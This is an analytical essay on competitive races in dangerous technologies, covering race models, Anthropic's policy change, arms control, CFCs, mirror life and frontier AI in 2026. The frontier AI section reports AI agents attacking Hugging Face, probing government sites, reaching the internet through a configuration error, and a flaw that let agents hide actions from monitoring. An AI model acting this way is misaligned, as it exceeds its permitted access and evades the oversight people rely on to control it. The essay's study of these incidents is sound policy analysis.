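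An actor who knows about the curse can allow for it. If several equally well-informed people have declined to do what she is about to do, that is evidence that she has overrated it. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a lone actor should proceed if the estimated benefit is above zero, while one of four actors should proceed only if it is more than one standard deviation of the error in her estimate. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people treat the curse as a general flaw of collective action, when it affects only those who fail to make this correction. The objection is fair, but the correction is hardest to make when the actor is also a rival, because she has a prize to win and may suspect that the others' caution is a bluff.

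Another objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied their peers have often done good, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case around this concession. But history is a poor guide to extinction risks, because it can only include unilateral acts that people survived. For example, Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland but did not wipe out the people there.

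Agreements are vulnerable for the same reason. If a pact to hold back needs every rival's consent, the rival with the lowest estimate of the danger, or the highest estimate of the pact's drawbacks, can block it.

### Cutting corners to finish first

Builders can also choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They say the model also fits other technology races with a large prize for the winner.

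Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

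Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team was going to win one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

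| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. So does a larger µ, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by skimping. More teams usually make it more dangerous. (The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.)

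The race is safest when teams don't know how capable each team is. If everyone does know, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader takes only 30% of full precautions and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If it were more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake it by being more reckless. The leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and two teams that know they are almost level take hardly any.

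Some evidence suggests that people take more risks with safety when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also reacted to their opponent's choice in the previous round. The players' general taste for risk couldn't explain the results by itself.

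### Seeing the other side stop

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes one choice and can't respond to the others. Real rivals can slow down, see what happens, and speed up again, which changes the problem a good deal.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop. Each step raises a firm's profits but might cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm with nobody left to race should stop once the next step's risk of disaster exceeds the percentage it would add to the firm's profits. If another month's work would add 3% to profits, the firm should accept a 1% risk of disaster but not a 4% risk.

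If each firm can instantly see when the other stops, both stop by the time the risk reaches that point. A firm is willing to stop first because it knows its rival will see this and then have no reason to go on alone. If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there are also outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

In Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the firms can change speed at any time. The paper compares racing with "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety research does. In one example, with specific profit figures and safety research moving at half the top speed of development, the firms race if the rate of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time. Above 1, pacing is stable but racing at top speed is not. Between 0.5 and 1, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

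In the low range, the firms race because both would earn more if both raced than if both went slowly, even allowing for the danger to themselves. The outcome resembles the two-rival game, but the reason is different. As long as the firms can watch each other, they avoid the prisoner's dilemma. They can keep to a slow pace whenever both prefer it, because a firm that sped up would gain little before its rival followed.

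Pacing can break down if firms can hide what they have built. Suppose each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay. In the same example, if the rate of disaster is a constant 0.6, pacing lasts only if the delay is below about 0.09 units of time. If the rate is 0.9, pacing can last with a delay of up to about 0.6 units, nearly seven times as long, because a firm that breaks away faces more danger while its lead is secret.

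Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency, while Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes races more dangerous. The two results are compatible because learning that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to hurry, while learning that a rival has slowed down gives the team a reason to slow down too, if it still has time to respond.

Firms' trust in each other matters, as well as their ability to see what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* also considers firms that suspect their rival might be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every stable outcome ends in disaster. When it is middling, the firms may stop at once or race forever. Quicker detection can do harm at this middling level, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

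The firms in both papers lose only their profits in a disaster, so they would race even at some levels of risk that the public would think insane. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the harm a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. An agreement between developers could end the contest, but they would still be impatient, and the rest of the world would still bear most of the harm.

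Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much darker conclusion that a greater danger doesn't slow a race once it has begun. The two-rival game gives a similar result if a single hidden fact decides the danger, like the hidden weakness in the dike, so that only the first use adds the risk p. A side that expects its rival to build then compares 0.5 × (1 − p) if it holds back with 1 × (1 − p) if it builds. The chance of survival is the same in both, so the side should build however large p is. Tan finds that a greater danger doesn't change when racers deploy the technology, but it does make deployment a worse bet. It therefore only widens the range of cases in which they deploy something they expect to lose by, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

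Tan assumes that the rival will continue regardless. In a RAND study that he discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon examine the choice before a race has started and find that a large enough danger can support mutual restraint. I put more weight on Tan's result for a race between strangers working in secret than for one between a few firms that watch each other closely. His cancellation also requires the second builder to add no danger of its own, which seems less likely when developers build different systems that could fail in different ways.

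### When the prize itself is dangerous

People who want their country to race for advanced AI often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that these advocates' own assumptions imply something else. They address the argument that the United States must be first to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) because whoever has it will be able to overpower every other state. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give a state this power, and that states are well informed and put survival first.

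If both are true, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. The United States could try to keep its rivals from copying the technology, but the better it succeeded, the more reason they would have to attack. It could also lose control of the system. Anything that could defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat the state that built it, and a leap in ability that large would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow the country's democracy.

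Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, the racer is presumably meant to get 2 and the other side 0. (Their table reverses these two payoffs, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did.) With the 2 going to the racer, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

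They also show how a state that cares only about its own survival could still choose to build. Suppose Washington thinks that a superintelligence it built would have a 10% chance of escaping its control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would be just as bad as losing control. Washington then has reason to build, because 10% is the smaller risk. It would have reason to hold back if an agreement could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

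*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. It sets out the prisoner's dilemma that racers face, then argues that they overestimate the value of winning and overlook how their own racing makes their opponents more likely to race.

I find Katzke and Futerman's argument persuasive against anyone who accepts that a powerful enough AI would be hard to control. But a government may believe in the prize and not the danger, or may think its own engineers are more careful than the other side's. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and they report that experts disagree, which is the kind of disagreement that can lead to the unilateralist's curse. The threat to democracy may also be a weak deterrent, since the people who decide whether to race might expect to end up in charge.

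### The first atomic bomb

The physicists who planned the American atomic bomb asked in 1942 whether its heat might set off a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it would not. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explained why in a 1946 Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. However hot the air became, it would lose energy by radiation faster than the reaction could supply it.

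Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, according to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck that Katzke and Futerman quote. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, his enmity towards Germany was below 1. Buck also reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been calculated at more than about three in a million.

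If so, that was a far stricter limit than the 1/3 in the two-rival game, but it was still a choice that one country made for everybody. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, of which only about 400 would have been American. And that leaves out everyone who would have lived later. (Buck was writing at second hand, many years afterwards, so the figure may not be what anyone used at the time.)

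In this case the danger did depend on a single unknown fact, whether a bomb could set fire to the air. If it could, the first bomb would do so, whoever built it. Americans who were sure that Germany would finish a bomb therefore couldn't have reduced this danger by stopping. But their reasoning held only if they were right about Germany. Bostrom and colleagues tell the story of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that a bomb might be possible and resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that the Germans were working on one, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

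The physicists could settle their disagreement about ignition by calculation because they largely understood the physics. Nobody today has an equivalent calculation for whether people could control a superintelligent AI.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which doesn't contain the pledge to pause.

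Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a fixed trigger to more flexible responses. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

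Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, goes further. It says the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do research on the most advanced systems.

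Anthropic could make everyone safer by staying in the race, but that depends on how much it reduces the risk from other developers. Suppose the others would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic stopped, and Anthropic's own work adds an independent 2% chance. Staying then makes everyone safer only if it lowers the others' risk below about 8.2%, for example through better safety research or by setting an example that they follow. If competition from Anthropic makes them hurry instead, staying increases their risk and adds Anthropic's own. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than the rest can make the same argument, so they could all keep going for this reason.

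*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise its key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. On this account, the pledge was closer to an offer in an assurance game than to a promise to stop alone. In the post's discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic complained that the old policy had never made clear when Anthropic would actually pause, because the decision ultimately depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. Another had expected such policies to work mainly by turning into regulation, and thought this had become extremely unlikely. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the change as abandoning an experiment in voluntary self-government.

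I think the critics have the stronger argument on one point. In an assurance game, an offer to stop if others do is useful only if rivals know what they would have to do to accept it and believe that the company making it would then stop. Anthropic's policy gave rivals little to rely on, because the company could revise it by itself and outsiders couldn't check its conditions. But it doesn't follow that Anthropic should have kept a promise to stop alone, since it would then have lost its position whether or not anyone else slowed down.

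A month before the change, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh infer that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But the answers fit a prisoner's dilemma just as well, since firms in one would also prefer a joint pause to a race, and neither man had to show whether he would carry on after the others had stopped.

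## When have rivals held back from a dangerous technology?

Rivals have sometimes held back from a dangerous technology, at least for a while. They have done so with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, biological weapons, nuclear weapons and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and to some extent with advanced AI in 2026.

In each case, it matters what a defector could gain by carrying on while others held back, and whether the others would have noticed. It also matters how many parties had to agree, whether a substitute existed, and whether people acted from fear of a common disaster or for some narrower advantage.

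### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, once cooled most refrigerators and propelled most aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. Two years later, about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They soon replaced this target with a near-total ban, and every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

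Fear spurred the talks, but the benefits of the cuts were also unusually large relative to their costs. The United States Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefit to Americans, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in and about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost, if the United States acted alone. A country in that position should hold back whatever the others do, so it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

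CFC manufacturers came to support limits out of commercial interest. DuPont, the largest, resisted limits for about a decade, then backed an international agreement in 1986. It was working on substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and would sell well only if CFCs were off the market.

Some people did cheat. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American atmospheric scientist, and his colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The rise could be detected without finding the factories because anyone with the right instruments could measure the gas in the air. Other scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where factories had apparently used CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheap. Emissions then fell again.

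### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers doubted that germs were much use in war, since they act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. Improving a cheap weapon of mass killing might also have shown poorer countries how to make one. So the United States lost little by stopping, even if the Soviet Union carried on.

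The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to every country that joined. Members promised not to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but they set up no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work was hidden in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the convention.

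Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he had believed that the United States also had a secret programme. If his superiors believed the same, the convention failed partly because an honest government had no way to prove that it was complying. Shared danger did not stop the Soviet programme either. By Alibek's account, it prepared large amounts of smallpox, which could have spread back to Soviet citizens.

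### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and underwater. Fallout was reaching people everywhere, and parents worried about radioactive strontium in milk. But the three governments kept testing underground, because they couldn't agree on enough inspections to catch a secret test. They gave up the tests that harmed bystanders and that others could easily detect, but kept a way to develop new bombs. France and China refused to sign and went on to test in the air, China until 1980.

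The superpowers later cut their numbers of nuclear weapons. At the height of the Cold War, each had about 12,000 pointed at the other, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. That is enough to devastate any country, so neither side had to give up its ability to retaliate. Each still has around 4,000 weapons, including those in storage, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*.

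Under New START, the United States and Russia could each see whether the other was complying. NPR reports that they exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of weapons over 15 years, and sent inspectors to each other's missile, bomber and submarine bases. These checks broke down before the treaty ended. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) reports that Russia suspended its part in inspections after invading Ukraine.

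New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year, but Donald Trump never formally replied. Trump later called the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and said he wanted a better one, preferably including China. Reuters puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, and China refuses to negotiate limits while the United States and Russia each have several times as many. Limits have been much harder to agree among three unequal rivals than they were between two of roughly equal strength.

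The United States and Russia may have kept some restraint without a treaty. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries talked. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Experts told Reuters that each side could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years. Without inspections, each may also have to plan for the worst the other might be doing.

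On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*. The declaration didn't require them to give up any warheads. It doesn't mention negotiating a treaty to reduce arsenals, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to Head Topics' *Trump Xi Putin Issue Peace Declaration at APEC 2026 Summit* (2026).

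### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about bacteria built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules by their shape, so such bacteria might infect people, animals and plants without much resistance. Few predators could eat the bacteria, so they might also spread almost everywhere.

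The scientists thought that building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade. They asked that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for it. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave up the goal.

Scientists have since met in Paris and Manchester to discuss limits, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a moratorium, but no dedicated treaty requires one. People disagree most about the steps that lead up to a mirror cell. For example, a mirror ribosome would assemble mirror-image proteins. It might be useful for making drugs, because the body breaks such molecules down slowly, but building one would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror organism.

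Those who stopped seem to have done so mainly because they feared a common disaster, since they had no rival to weaken and no substitute to sell. But they gave up little, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium soon, and chemists can already make small mirror-image molecules without one. Restraint will be harder once many laboratories can build mirror bacteria, because any laboratory that disagrees about the danger could go ahead.

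### Frontier AI in 2026

In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes them as writing that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a joint slowdown possible. As thezvi points out, they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

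In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons to pace the development of frontier AI. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) had attacked the company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

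Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same, and Elon Musk of xAI posted that Amodei was right. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

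**Pauses after a company's own incidents.** OpenAI halted training in September for the second time in three months. The first halt followed the attack on Hugging Face. The second came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI linked the second halt to a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). It fixed the flaws it found and resumed after 11 days, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (ANI). Anthropic, which had also had incidents, said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments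 for several weeks.

These pauses are weak evidence of whether rivals can restrain each other. A company whose agents break into other people's computers has its own reasons to stop, such as lawsuits and lost customers, and can start again once it has fixed the problem. No competitor had to stop at the same time, and OpenAI didn't make its restart depend on what competitors did.

Governments have also forced delays. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models.

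On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, reports that he said no safety or security incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

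This is the closest any AI company has come to giving up a competitive gain for safety, but there are reasons not to make too much of it. Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier that month, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. It also began waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop future ones, but that is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, a comparison that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays from Reuters. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, so if the delay was meant to get others to follow, it hadn't yet done so.

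Anthropic might also gain from the slowdown it recommends. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. One entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker thinks strict rules would suit established companies that can afford many lawyers. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the news of the six-week delay. The price might have risen for other reasons, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

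None of this shows that Amodei is insincere, because people can support a policy out of both fear and a desire for profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Some of his critics want much stricter limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

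**Agreements between rivals.** On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the accord encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It could make each company easier to watch, but a company could comply fully without slowing down.

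The United States and China have agreed on even less. American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side dismissed the danger as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China saw any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The two governments did agree later that year to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

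After a summit in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold further talks and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. An expert quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* says that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement.

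Neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted a limit on how fast its companies develop AI. Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Chinese critics called Amodei's proposal for a slowdown a Cold War playbook. They had some grounds for suspicion, because the plan would also keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. China has little reason to accept a slowdown that would preserve an American lead.

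### Comparing the cases

| | Gain from defecting | Could others see it? | Who had to agree | Substitute | Main reason for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Small savings | Yes, by sampling the air | A few large producers, then everyone | Yes, within a few years | Self-interest, after fear started the talks |
| Biological weapons | Small for the US; Soviet leaders apparently thought it large | Hardly at all | Two superpowers, then everyone | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | Self-interest in the US |
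| Nuclear tests in the air | Small | Yes, from far away | Three states | Underground tests | Fear of fallout, and easy detection |
| Nuclear stockpiles | Small while both could retaliate | Yes, with inspections | Two states, and now perhaps three | The remaining weapons | Mostly self-interest |
| Mirror life | Small so far | Perhaps not | A few laboratories, later many | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Fear of a common disaster |
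| Frontier AI | Possibly enormous | Only partly | Several companies and at least two states | None for the most capable systems | Mostly the companies' own incidents |

Where restraint lasted, the parties gave up little. Countries that stopped using CFCs still had refrigerators, and the superpowers cut their arsenals without losing the power to destroy each other. In the two-rival game, a side that holds back alone loses half its payoff. The United States seems to have expected to lose far less when it gave up biological weapons, which would explain why it went first.

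By contrast, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union held back from building the hydrogen bomb, which both thought might decide the contest between them. In 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission opposed a crash programme to build one, and two of them called the weapon an evil thing in any light. Truman went ahead in January 1950, largely because he expected the Soviet Union to build one anyway. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness.

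It also helped when cheating was easier to detect. Scientists exposed the CFC-11 cheats within about six years, while Soviet leaders kept much of their weapons programme secret for two decades. The stakes may explain some of the difference, since a government will go to far more trouble to hide a weapons programme than a foam factory will to hide its ingredients.

These agreements didn't need everyone's consent at the start. The test ban worked between the main rivals although two nuclear powers ignored it, and the Montreal Protocol began with a small minority of the world's countries. But a latecomer can upset an agreement others have already made, as China has by expanding its arsenal.

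Advanced AI looks like a poor candidate for restraint by these standards. If it is as powerful as its developers expect, it has no substitute, and a developer that goes ahead while others hold back has a great deal to gain. Outsiders see only part of what a company does, and the company itself can miss things. The Straits Times reports that two groups of outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions at OpenAI from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

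AI developers have one advantage over the planners of the hydrogen bomb because their systems are already causing smaller accidents. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no company had solved the problems of control well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A series of minor disasters may persuade people to hold back when a theoretical argument would not have.

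### What the record leaves out

Five cases are too few to show which conditions matter most. If each of the first four columns of the table had only two possible answers, there would be 16 combinations, and most have never occurred. In the older cases, the technology usually offered only a small gain and also had a substitute, so we can't tell which of the two made restraint possible. We have no example of rivals giving up a hugely valuable technology when they could easily monitor each other. People who want to slow AI down hope to create that situation.

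Restraint is also easy to explain after the fact. Historians can credit the Montreal Protocol to frightened scientists, skilful diplomats or DuPont's profits, and each explanation fits what happened. If the treaty had failed, DuPont's long resistance would have seemed a good explanation too. Later disclosures can also change whether a case counts as restraint. If Yeltsin had denied that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, and nobody from Biopreparat had talked about it, the Biological Weapons Convention might still look like proof that a shared horror of disease can restrain rivals without inspections.

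Looking for more cases can't fill the worst gap in the record, because a failure that kills everyone leaves no historians to record it. Suppose that rivals in each of many worlds face five dangerous technologies, and that a single failure of restraint kills everyone in that world. If restraint succeeds 95% of the time, about 77% of worlds survive all five. If it succeeds half the time, only about 3% do. Whether restraint is reliable there or not, historians in every surviving world find the same record of five successes.

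One of these historians might still reason that she probably lives in a reliable world, because far more of those survive. If the two kinds were equally common at first, the odds would be about 25 to 1. Others would reply that she couldn't have observed anything except survival, so her survival isn't evidence either way. Philosophers disagree about who is right. But even if she is right, she can't find out which agreements break down and why, because there are no historians in the worlds where agreements broke down.

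We can study only failures that left survivors. People learned from the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk how easily a government could hide a forbidden programme and lie about an accident. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the leak killed dozens of people, and everyone else survived to ask what had happened.

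## What can make restraint pay for each competitor?

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), Garrett Hardin argued that asking people to have fewer children for everyone's sake is self-defeating. Those who comply will have smaller families than those who don't, so if children tend to share their parents' attitudes, conscience becomes rarer in each generation. He added that such appeals do harm even in the short run, because someone asked to hold back suspects that others will condemn him if he refuses and think him a fool if he agrees.

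Hardin's alternative was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". His examples of coercion were as ordinary as taxes and parking meters, which most people put up with because they apply to everyone. He also wanted governments to stop treating family size as each family's own decision.

He said his argument would work whether children got their conscience from genes or from upbringing, but it requires them to get it from their parents. Suppose half of all couples heed the appeal and have two children, while the rest have three. If children always take after their parents, the share who heed the appeal falls from 50% to 40% in one generation and to 23% in three. If only three children in ten copy their parents and the rest copy an adult picked at random, the share falls to 47% in one generation, and schools might make up the loss.

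Most countries whose birth rates have fallen below replacement never forced anyone to have a small family. Sen (1997) compares India with China in *Population policy* and concludes that giving young women more power to decide, through literacy and jobs, lowers birth rates more securely than coercion and often much faster. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he reports that the fertility rate in Kerala, an Indian state where most women can read, fell from 3.0 to 1.8 between 1979 and 1991, while China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0 under the one-child policy. According to Business Standard's *One-child policy not main factor in China's birth control*, he also attributes most of China's decline to women's schooling and jobs. China's rate had already halved during the 1970s, though officials were putting heavy pressure on couples then too.

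Coercion also did great harm. India sterilised about 8 million people in 1976–77. Many of them had faced threats to their pay or rations, and some died after botched operations. Chinese officials forced women to have abortions, and many couples limited to one child made sure it was a boy.

Couples who choose small families for their own reasons don't need to be motivated by concern about population. Schooling, work and contraception changed how much another child would cost them and what else they could do. This is the easiest way to make restraint worthwhile, but it works only if people have some private reason to hold back. A government that expects a new weapon to put it ahead of its rivals has a reason to keep developing it.

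### Commons that their users govern

Hardin thought that people who share a pasture will ruin it unless the state or private owners take it over. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999), in *Revisiting the Commons*, reply that people have made and enforced their own rules for shared resources for thousands of years. On the grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet, Russia and China had settled their herders in state collectives, and China later divided the land among households. Mongolia let its herders keep moving between shared seasonal pastures. In the satellite images they describe, about three quarters of the Russian pasture had degraded, and more than a third of the Chinese, but only a tenth of the Mongolian.

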